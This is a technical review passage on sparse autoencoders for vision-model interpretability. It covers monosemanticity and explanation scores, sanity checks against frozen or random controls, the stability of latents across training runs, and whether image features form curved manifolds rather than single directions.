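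The score also depends on the image encoder used to measure similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP-2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 in DINOv3. Monosemanticity scores were highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. In Pach and colleagues' appendix, the original entries of CLIP's vectors score an average of 0.01 when similarity is measured with DINOv2 and 0.48 when it is measured with CLIP, so a score is meaningless without its baseline. The ranking of units seems to depend less on the encoder, since people agreed with the two versions about equally often.

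Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't need a separate encoder. It compares two images by the latents that are on for each:

similarity = latents on for both images / latents on for at least one

A latent scores highly if the images that activate it have many other latents in common. For example, a latent for bird wings should score highly because wings usually appear with beaks and feathers. But a latent for the colour red could score poorly even if it responds to nothing else, because red things may have little else in common.

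They also tested whether either score predicts what happens when latents are removed. For each of 18 autoencoders per vision model, they trained a classifier on the latents, then removed the latent that mattered most for a class. Autoencoders with higher average monosemanticity scores tended to lose more accuracy on that class, with correlations of 0.88 for DINOv3, 0.82 for BLIP-2 and 0.72 for CLIP. The average score is therefore somewhat informative for comparing trained autoencoders. But autoencoders with fewer active latents tended to have both higher scores and larger drops in accuracy, so sparsity could explain much of the correlation.

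### Asking a language model to explain a latent

A fixed list of labels can't cover everything a latent might represent. Chiaburu and colleagues therefore adapted a method from research on language models, which scores an explanation by how well it predicts a latent's activations. For images, it has five steps:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
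2. Find the ten images that activate a latent most. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions and activations for five of them.
3. Ask Gemma for a one-sentence explanation of what activates the latent.
4. Give Gemma this explanation with the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation of every square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

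A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the explanation doesn't help. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares, the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the method depends on what the captions describe.

A high score doesn't prove that a latent is monosemantic. Gemma's explanation of one latent as green vegetation scored 0.76, but the examples it was given included a square of blue sky and white clouds with an activation of 6, compared with 5 for a square of grass. The latent may respond to more than vegetation, or the caption for the sky square may have left out some leaves.

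Chiaburu and colleagues also compared Gemma with people. After they removed participants whose explanations were missing or very vague, 16 remained. Each participant explained two latents, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted activations for new images. The correlation between Gemma's scores and the participants' was 0.62, but it is based on 14 images, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The study used only two latents, both with fairly obvious meanings, so it can't show whether the score would rank clear and confusing latents as people would.

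### Low scores from dense autoencoders

The main experiment covered all 27 combinations of three autoencoder designs, three vision models and three image collections. Each autoencoder had 12,288 latents and was trained on patch vectors. The scores are averages over about 200 latents with high average activations, so they may not be typical of the whole dictionary.

| Autoencoder | Share of latents active | Variance explained | Mean explanation score |
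|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | About 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | About 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Chiaburu and colleagues rightly conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable latents, but the first two designs are poor tests of *sparse* autoencoders. A fifth of the 12,288 latents are active, which is about 2,450 for a vector of at most 768 numbers. By comparison, CFM uses 12 latents per patch. Klotz and colleagues found that matching got worse when more than 32 of 1,024 latents were active.

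Poor sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the standard autoencoders had more active latents than the TopK ones and still scored higher. But the Matching Pursuit design, the only one with few active latents, had the highest average score. A fairer test would vary the number of active latents within one design.

The latents were at least easier to explain than the original entries of the vector. In the last layer of DINOv2, the average scores were 0.35 for latents and 0.28 for entries. The comparison is much less reliable in earlier layers, where most of the entries dropped out of it because their actual and predicted activations were all zero.

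Chiaburu and colleagues also checked whether seven common measures agree across the 27 autoencoders. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of these correlations were in the opposite direction to the one expected. For example, in theory an autoencoder should have both few active latents and clearly different dictionary directions, but the sparser autoencoders were more likely to contain two nearly identical directions. The explanation score and the monosemanticity score were not clearly related.

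These results are less damaging than they look. The share of active latents was almost the same for all nine autoencoders of each design, so a correlation with sparsity mostly reflects the choice among three designs, which differ in other ways too. Chiaburu and colleagues also calculate monosemanticity scores by dividing by the number of image pairs, as in an earlier version of Pach and colleagues' paper. The published version divides by the total weight of the pairs.

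The difference matters most for latents that are rarely active. The invented parrot unit scored 0.68 by the published formula, but in a collection of 1,000 images it would score less than 0.000002 by the earlier one. This helps explain why the Matching Pursuit latents had the lowest monosemanticity scores but, on average, the best explanation scores.

### Are image features harder to explain than text or proteins?

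Chiaburu and colleagues report a score of 0.35 for a standard autoencoder trained on bird pictures, compared with published scores of about 0.15 for a language model and about 0.66 for a protein model. These numbers don't show that protein features are the clearest, because each study used different models to write and test the explanations: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for text, Claude 3.5 for proteins and Gemma for images.

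The score depends heavily on the explainer. On the same autoencoder, it rose from 0.20 with a small version of Gemma to 0.35 with a larger one, an increase as large as the entire score for text. The image study had another source of error, because Gemma saw only captions of the texture, shapes and colours in each square. A low score could mean that the captions left out what the latent detects.

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) compares images and text within one model, Qwen2.5-VL, using a single autoencoder trained on both. In layer 15, the monosemanticity score was 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text, which suggests that image features are harder to separate. This comparison avoids the problem of different explainers, but the scores are comparable only if random images and random pieces of text have similar baselines. The baseline for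 images alone can vary from 0.01 to 0.48 depending on the encoder.

### Must a real feature match a human concept?

A network can represent and use a feature that doesn't match anything people have a word for. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched latents represent low-level or background properties that the model uses. The latents that follow GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather are a similar case.

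A feature can match a human concept even if the network doesn't use it. The TAPAScore tests whether a latent responds when the picture changes, but researchers would have to ablate or steer the latent to find out whether the network uses it.

The linear representation hypothesis is specifically about concepts that people recognise, and Chiaburu and colleagues present their low scores as a challenge to it. But a linear probe tests for a concept along a single direction, so where a probe succeeds and an autoencoder fails, the problem is more likely to be the autoencoder than the hypothesis.

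An unmatched latent needs other evidence that it is a feature people don't understand, such as a consistent effect when researchers ablate it, or a close counterpart in a separately trained autoencoder that random controls lack. Without this requirement, every unmatched latent could be excused, and no result could count against an autoencoder. If probes can read the pattern on a bird's belly from the activation vectors but not from any combination of latents, the dictionary is missing something that people recognise, however many unfamiliar features it contains.

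## Do the features survive retraining and comparison with random controls?

If a latent corresponds to something in the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it again, and a partly random autoencoder should do clearly worse. On language models, these partly random autoencoders come close to trained ones. In one study of vision models, 12 to 70 per cent of latents had a working counterpart in another run, depending on the layer, the model and the size of the dictionary.

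### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions in which one part stays at or near random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** The dictionary directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
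- **Frozen encoder:** The weights that determine what activates each latent stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 latents with about 160 active at a time. The probing score is how accurately the best single latent predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment, and 0.5 is chance. For causal editing, the researchers swapped latent values to try to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders.

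| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version was also nearly as interpretable as the fully trained version. Automatically written descriptions of latents predicted which texts activate them with an average accuracy of 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

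Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests can't prove that an autoencoder has found the network's features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. The conclusion seems right, but their claim that the frozen versions "match" trained ones is too strong. No single frozen version came close to the trained ones on every measure. Across several layers and models, trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

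The frozen versions also learn more than their names suggest. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which lowers that reachable cosine to about 0.31. The causal editing score was still 0.68, well above the 0.55 for a completely frozen decoder, so small movements seem to help a lot.

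Interpretability depends on what activates a latent, which both frozen-decoder versions can still learn. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control, and only about 30 per cent of its latents had an accuracy above 0.7. That is still a fair share, probably because even random weights tend to group similar inputs.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover features that are known in advance. They built synthetic activation vectors of length 100 from 3,200 features. Each vector contained about 20 features, and some features were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Yet TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common.

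### The check on CLIP

The evidence for vision models is much thinner. Korznikov and colleagues took autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues had trained on layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a small CLIP model and compared them with autoencoders whose weights were all random. They picked rarely active latents and looked at images that activated each one to different degrees.

Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This check was visual, with no scores or independent raters. It also didn't include the frozen versions, so it can't show how close those would come to trained autoencoders on images.

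Klotz and colleagues found that their untrained control autoencoder hardly responded to edited photographs, which is better evidence that training matters in vision models. But a completely untrained autoencoder is easier to outperform than one with a single frozen part.

### Tying the dictionary to real data

To compare two training runs, researchers pair each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so that the paired directions are as similar as possible overall. The stability score is then the average cosine:

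stability = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)

Here n is the number of latents, dᵢ is a direction from the first run, and d′ᵢ is the direction matched to it from the second. The score is 1 when the two dictionaries are identical.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this on DINOv2 over four runs that differed only in random seed. TopK autoencoders averaged just 0.54, which the paper interprets as roughly half of the concepts surviving retraining and half being new. But the average could also be 0.54 if most latents had only loosely similar partners.

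Their solution is to build every direction from real data:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Each c is the average of a group of similar activation vectors, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. A direction might be 0.7 times the average for rabbit ears plus 0.3 times the average for white fur. An ordinary dictionary direction can point anywhere, including where there is no data, but these directions must be weighted averages of the 32,000 group averages. The "relaxed" version adds a small correction of limited length to each direction, which improves reconstruction.

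| Autoencoder | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The archetypal version raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction. It also separated known objects better. In collages of four objects, its best latent for each object detected that object with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for TopK.

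### How much comes from the starting point?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that archetypal autoencoders are more stable because of how training starts. Every archetypal run begins with the same group averages as its dictionary, so two runs agree perfectly before training, whereas runs of an ordinary autoencoder begin with different random directions.

They tested this on DINOv2 by giving an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same starting directions. The table gives the distance between two runs, defined as 1 minus the stability score.

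| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

With the shared start, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. Brzozowski and Chung then trained archetypal autoencoders on a language model, Pythia-160M, starting each run from a different random point. The runs moved closer together, but the archetypal constraint slowed their convergence. After 50 million tokens, the distance between them was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders.

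This is a strong objection to using the 0.93 as evidence that the latents belong to DINOv2. Two runs that start in the same place and don't move far will agree whether or not they have found real features. But the vision experiment used only pictures of rabbits and one group of settings, and Brzozowski and Chung didn't try random starts for the archetypal version on DINOv2. Their criticism also doesn't directly affect the collage result, which compares a dictionary with known objects instead of with another run.

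Cosine similarity can also mislead. If all activation vectors share a large average component, directions near that average look similar whatever they represent. In DINOv2, the average cosine between group averages fell from 0.30 to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean vector. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

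### Replacing the encoder

An encoder has to estimate all the latents' values in a single step, and its errors affect how the dictionary develops. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that these errors push separate runs apart. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder, so it is no longer strictly an autoencoder. It repeats these steps:

1. For each activation vector, search for the sparse combination of current directions that best rebuilds it.
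2. Keep the directions selected, but recalculate their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. Update the dictionary, with a penalty when very similar directions are active together.

They compared ConSDL with six autoencoder designs on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, using three runs per setting. ConSDL's stability averaged 0.84, 17.6 per cent above the average of the other designs but only 1.9 per cent above the best. The correlation between runs of its latents' values averaged 0.78, 13.3 per cent above the best alternative.

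In a CLIP dictionary of 12,288 latents, about 9,000 ConSDL latents had close counterparts in the other runs (an average cosine similarity above 0.7), compared with about 4,000 for a standard autoencoder.

Duplicate latents can also raise a dictionary's stability score. Removing ConSDL's penalty on similar directions raised its stability on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but also increased the number of duplicate latents from about one to 5,564.

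Choi and colleagues found that, on synthetic data with known features, designs that agreed more between runs also tended to recover more of the true directions (a correlation of 0.90). They caution that agreement doesn't prove recovery on real activations. ConSDL's latents were not consistently better for classifying images. The best single latent did slightly better than the alternatives on CLIP, but the best five did slightly worse than most of them on DINOv2. ConSDL also takes more compute to train.

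### Does removing a matched latent have the same effect?

Two latents can have nearly the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched latents do. Li ablated a latent from one run, separately ablated its match from another, and measured how differently the two ablations changed the encoder's output:

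error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from the first ablation, δ′ is the change from the second, and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error when δ′ is exactly half of δ on every image.

Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each autoencoder. Every latent had a match in each of the four other runs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

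| Setting | Latents in dictionary | Pairs that passed | Sampled latents that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li matched the latents with those of autoencoders with random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches, so pairs rarely pass by luck. These controls are less demanding than those of Korznikov and colleagues, because a random direction is very unlikely to resemble a particular trained one, even if the random autoencoder does well overall.

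Dictionary size seems to matter. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, 41 per cent of pairs passed, compared with 70 per cent for 3,072 latents. The low share in layer 6 may be due to the layer itself or to the density of its autoencoders, which averaged 552 active latents per token.

Similar directions were necessary but not enough. In layer 6, 512 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both their dictionary directions and their encoder weights, and 208 of these still failed. Stability scores based on directions alone can therefore overstate how much of a dictionary is reproducible.

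Li found little evidence that the failures were due to feature splitting, where one latent in the first run corresponds to several in the second. When Li replaced the single match with a selected group of up to eight latents, hardly any more pairs passed (1,795 instead of 1,790 in the third setting). A weighted combination of all the latents in the second run raised that count only to 1,852.

Li also tried to use outlines of everyday objects to test whether matched latents keep the same name. Over 90% of the sampled latents didn't match any object well enough to be named. The study shows that many latents have reproducible effects, but not that they have the same meaning for people.

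### Would more training data help?

Li's autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images. For DINOv2, that is about a million activation vectors, and training each autoencoder used them roughly 80 times. Using more images might have increased the agreement between runs.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found such an effect in language models when they compared autoencoders trained on less data with references trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But in one set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents had a strict match in the reference with 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did with 50 million. More data did not consistently make the latents easier to describe, so neither good reconstruction nor a clear description shows that a latent is reproducible.

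The study covered three language models and no vision models. More data alone is unlikely to solve the problem for vision, because Fel and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders for 50 passes over more than 250 million DINOv2 vectors, and the autoencoders still scored only 0.54.

### One dictionary for three vision models

A feature that several networks share is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features by training one set of 6,144 latents on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled images.

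Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same latents. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and uses the resulting latents to rebuild the activations of all three. A latent that only helps to rebuild DINOv2's activations does little to reduce the other two models' reconstruction errors, so training favours latents that are useful for all three.

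To find out which latents are shared, Thasarathan and colleagues compared how often each one is active in each model:

firing entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the latent's activations that come from each model. The score is 1 if the latent is active equally often in all three, and 0 if it is active in only one. The distribution peaked close to 1, with more than 1,000 latents at the peak, including ones for colours, curves, bolts and dog faces.

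Models can activate a latent equally often but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often all three models activated a latent at the same place. For roughly the 100 most important latents, all three did so in 50 to 80 per cent of activations, and the share was lower for less important latents. The most important latents are therefore shared to a considerable degree, although the training objective encourages such sharing.

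They then compared the shared dictionary with autoencoders trained on each model separately. Between 23 and 38 per cent of the shared latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, compared with none for random directions:

| Model | Shared latents also found by a separate autoencoder |
|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% |
| DINOv2 | 26% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 38% |

Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. This is possible, but two autoencoders trained separately on the same model also learn some latents that don't match. Without a comparison to such a pair, it is hard to tell how many of the unmatched latents are due to joint training and how many to ordinary variation between training runs.

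The same problem affects latents that seem specific to one model. Some were active only in DINOv2 and responded to perspective lines, slopes and the corners of boxes. Given Ferrando and colleagues' results for Gemma's image encoder, these features may not be specific to DINOv2.

### What can we infer from a latent that doesn't return?

A latent that doesn't reappear after retraining isn't necessarily noise, because another run may represent the same thing with different latents. In Choi and colleagues' small CLIP dictionary, one latent covered golden retrievers, while the larger dictionary had six related latents for things like fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. The retriever latent had no exact counterpart, but both dictionaries contained information about retrievers. Instability is therefore a reason not to treat one dictionary as the network's list of features, or to estimate the number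 of features by counting its latents. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network represents a particular concept.

Unstable latents may also matter less to the network. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many latents returned in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, and together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, which suggests a geometric reason for some of the instability. These results may not hold for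 vision models.

A latent that reappears after retraining may still be an artifact of the method. Karvonen and colleagues' chess latents for pairs of pieces may be an example. Every run has the same sparsity objective, so retraining the autoencoder could produce the same pairs even if the network represents the pieces separately.

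## Are the features of images single directions?

Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a single direction, and separate training runs can find the same latents even if that assumption is wrong. The assumption suits a property that is either absent or present to some degree, such as graffiti on a freight car. It suits angle, position, size and lighting less well. A curve, for example, always has some orientation, and orientations form a circle with no natural place to divide it. There is now fairly good evidence that some features of images occupy curved regions instead of single directions. A sparse autoencoder can describe such a region only in pieces, and the number of pieces may depend more on the autoencoder than on the network.

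### Cutting a circle into latents

Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ of a curve with two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ). As the curve turns, the activation vector moves around a circle of radius 1. If an autoencoder has eight latents for curves, with evenly spaced directions, each covers 45 degrees, or 22.5 degrees if there are 16. The layer contains one continuous variable, so neither eight nor 16 is the true number of curve features.

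Training doesn't determine a single number either. The table compares two rules for which latents can be active. With only the nearest latent active, the reconstruction misses some of the variance, while two neighbouring latents together can reconstruct every orientation exactly. The last column gives the average sum of the two latents' values, which the sparsity penalty pushes down.

| Latents | Each covers | Variance missed by one latent | Sum of values for two latents |
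|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18.2% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% | 1.01 |

Adding latents always helps, but the gains soon become tiny. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that autoencoders trained on points from a circle slightly reduced their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active less often.

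The position of the cuts is arbitrary too. Turning all eight directions by 10 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, so two training runs could describe the same circle with no latents in common. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this is one reason latents often don't reappear after retraining. This is plausible, but confirming it would require showing that the unstable latents belong to continuous families like this one.

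### InceptionV1's curves as one shape

The missing curve detectors, which fill the gaps between InceptionV1's curve neurons, look like more slices of such a circle. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, cites her earlier evidence that the curve latents form a manifold, a smooth shape with few dimensions. The paper develops a way to group features that are rotated or mirrored copies of one another.

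A group crosscoder takes the activation vector at one point in an image and predicts the vectors at the matching point in 32 versions of the image: 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and their mirror images. Each latent has 32 dictionary directions instead of one. If two latents detect the same shape at different angles, shifting one latent's list of directions by the right number of steps should make it match the other's. Gorton compared each pair of latents under all 32 transformations and kept the highest similarity.

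In InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, the latents formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had earlier identified by hand. The method also distinguished curves from lines. As their shapes would suggest, a curve latent matched itself only after a full turn, while a line latent did so after half a turn.

The crosscoder's clusters were clearer than those from an ordinary autoencoder, but the comparison favored the crosscoder. Gorton allowed for rotation when comparing the crosscoder's latents, which helped group rotated copies together, but used plain cosine similarity for the ordinary autoencoder's. A researcher also has to choose the transformation in advance and apply it to the images, which is easy for rotating a photograph but hard for changing the position of the sun in it.

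### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the unit of the dictionary instead. Their block-sparse featurizer divides the dictionary into small blocks of directions and allows only a few blocks to be active at once. An active block contributes

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_b d_b

where each d is a direction in the block and each z can be positive or negative. The length of the list of z values shows how strongly the feature is present, and their proportions show which version of it is present. For the circle above, one block with two directions would be enough, and there would be no need to choose between eight slices and 16.

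In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues gave it 16 dimensions and tracked its contribution as they rotated a synthetic curve. The contribution traced a closed loop, but not a flat circle. About 59 per cent of its variance came from a component that repeated every 360 degrees, 18 per cent from one that repeated every 180 degrees, and 12 per cent from one that repeated every 120 degrees. The 180-degree component could explain why some of InceptionV1's neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

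Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve latents are an artifact of the autoencoder. This is only partly convincing, because InceptionV1's own curve neurons also divide the full circle of orientations into slices, and the next layer takes its input from those neurons. The block gives a neater description of what the layer represents, but the slices are part of how the network computes.

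They also trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3. The average block used only about three of its 16 available dimensions. Describing the activations took fewer bits with blocks than with single directions, and the best block size was between two and four. Much of the reduction comes from needing fewer bits to specify which blocks or latents are active. For example, specifying 8 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits, while specifying 32 active latents out of 4,000 takes about 265.

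These results suggest that many features of images have several dimensions, but a block with several dimensions could instead hold a few separate features that tend to appear together or resemble one another. One DINOv3 block covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, with images changing smoothly from leaves to florets across it. This could be one feature or two, and people ask much the same question about polysemantic neurons.

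Lighting is a better test because a computer can control it exactly. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a virtual sun around them. The strength of one block varied with the amount of light on the object, and the strength of another varied with the shadows, whatever the object was. They had searched for the blocks that varied most closely with the lighting, so the result shows that such blocks exist but doesn't show that they are typical.

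### What DINOv2's dictionary contains

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with the usual assumption that features are single directions, then looked for places where it failed. Their archetypal autoencoder, trained on DINOv2, had 32,000 latents, with eight active per token, and explained more than 88 per cent of the variance.

To find out which latents matter for a task, they trained a simple linear predictor on DINOv2's activations and multiplied each latent's average activation by its effect on the prediction. Three tasks used rather different parts of the dictionary:

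- Classification used the widest range of latents.
- Segmentation, which divides an image into labelled regions, relied on latents for the edges of objects.
- Depth estimation used latents for perspective lines, shadows, and changes between fine and coarse texture.

Some of the most important latents for classification were active everywhere except on the object. For rabbits, one such latent was active on the grass and background but not on the rabbit, and it switched off when the researchers removed the rabbit. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They show that heatmaps can mislead, since a person who saw only the active patches would probably label this latent "grass".

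Other findings fit less well with the idea that features are separate, rarely active directions. Three latents were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Some pairs of latents, such as those for white and black shirts, had nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents for what may be a single axis in DINOv2. The dictionary directions were also more alike than random ones, although features that share a crowded space should spread out to limit interference. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because an archetypal autoencoder can only use weighted averages of actual activation vectors as directions.

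Fel and colleagues also examined DINOv2's tokens without a dictionary. Within one image, the tokens lay close to a low-dimensional surface and changed smoothly across each object. The smoothness remained after they removed the position information, so it didn't come only from neighbouring patches having similar positions.

### Tokens as mixtures of prototypes

To explain these findings, *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that a token is a sum of mixtures. Picture three prototypes, a rabbit, a cat and a horse, as the corners of a triangle. Any mixture of them, such as 80 per cent rabbit and 20 per cent cat, is a point inside the triangle. A second triangle might have brown, white and black at its corners. The token for a patch of brown rabbit is then a point from the first triangle plus a point from the second:

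x = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃) + (v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + v₃c₃)

The a's are the animal prototypes and the c's are the colours. The weights in each bracket are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all possible sums is called a Minkowski sum, which is why the proposal is called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. As a simpler example, adding every point on a horizontal line segment to every point on a vertical one fills a rectangle.

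Activation along a direction can always increase, but a mixture has a limit, which is the main difference between them. For example, a mixture can't be more than 100 per cent rabbit. This could explain why steering often stops working, or spoils the output, when researchers raise a latent's activation too far.

The argument for the proposal starts from attention. Each attention head in a transformer takes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. This matches the form the proposal describes, but the vectors being averaged change with every image, so the argument doesn't show that DINOv2 has fixed prototypes for rabbits or for brown.

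The experiments are suggestive at best, and Fel and colleagues present them as compatible evidence rather than proof. In one, a straight line between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. But that path was made of real tokens, so it was almost certain to stay close. In another, mixtures of only ten prototypes per image rebuilt the tokens as accurately as the autoencoder, but the prototypes could adapt to each image, whereas the autoencoder had to use the same dictionary for all images.

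Even if the proposal is right, activations from one layer are not enough to recover the groups of prototypes. For instance, a line segment of length 4 is the sum of segments of length 1 and 3, and also of two segments of length 2. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between the possibilities.

### Each design finds what it assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an autoencoder's design limits which features it can find. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three kinds of input lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line. A single latent can isolate the inputs at 3 but not those at 2, because any threshold that includes the inputs at 2 also includes those at 1 or those at 3.

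TopK latents compete, which allows more flexible boundaries, but the number of active latents, k, is the same for every vector. This suits features that all have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five artificial clusters that had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. This should be less of a problem for BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents.

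Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, measures the distance from an activation vector to each of a set of learned prototypes and turns the distances into weights that add up to 1. They tested it on artificial data that included a cluster no flat boundary could separate from the rest. SpaDE's best latent detected that cluster with an F1 of 1, compared with at most 0.5 for ReLU and JumpReLU. SpaDE also had the best class detectors for DINOv2 activations from ten kinds of image, with a perfect F1 for four of them, including French horns and petrol pumps. But these classes are easy to tell apart, and each dictionary had just 200 latents, fewer than the 768 entries in the activation vector. Hindupur and colleagues say that SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they don't claim that it is the best design in general.

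Nested concepts need a different design. Costa and colleagues (2025) developed the matching pursuit autoencoder for concepts such as "bird" and "parrot", where the second only makes sense within the first. Suppose an activation vector is 3 times a bird direction plus 1 times a direction for what distinguishes parrots from other birds. The dictionary also includes a tree direction, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the bird direction and is at right angles to the parrot direction. The table shows how far the vector points in each direction.

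| Latent | At first | After subtracting the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 3 | 0 |
| Tree | 1.8 | 0 |
| Parrot | 1 | 1 |

An autoencoder that picks the two largest values at once picks bird and tree. Matching pursuit picks bird, subtracts its contribution, and then picks parrot. An ordinary encoder can avoid some of these errors by learning weights that differ from the dictionary directions, but it still has to select all its latents in one step. Bağcı et al. and Chiaburu et al. both reported good results for matching pursuit, but those results don't show that its latents were nested as intended.

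### Is a dictionary of slices still useful?

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a curved region. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents is active together across the whole region, and their relative strengths indicate the position within it. In "shattering", each latent covers its own piece of the region, like the eight curve latents. In "dilution", many overlapping latents are active at once, and no small group represents the whole region.

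They trained TopK autoencoders on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. Capture worked best with about four active latents, and allowing many more led to dilution. In real activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found mostly dilution. On average, reconstructing a concept such as temperature or the day of the week took many more latents than the concept had dimensions.

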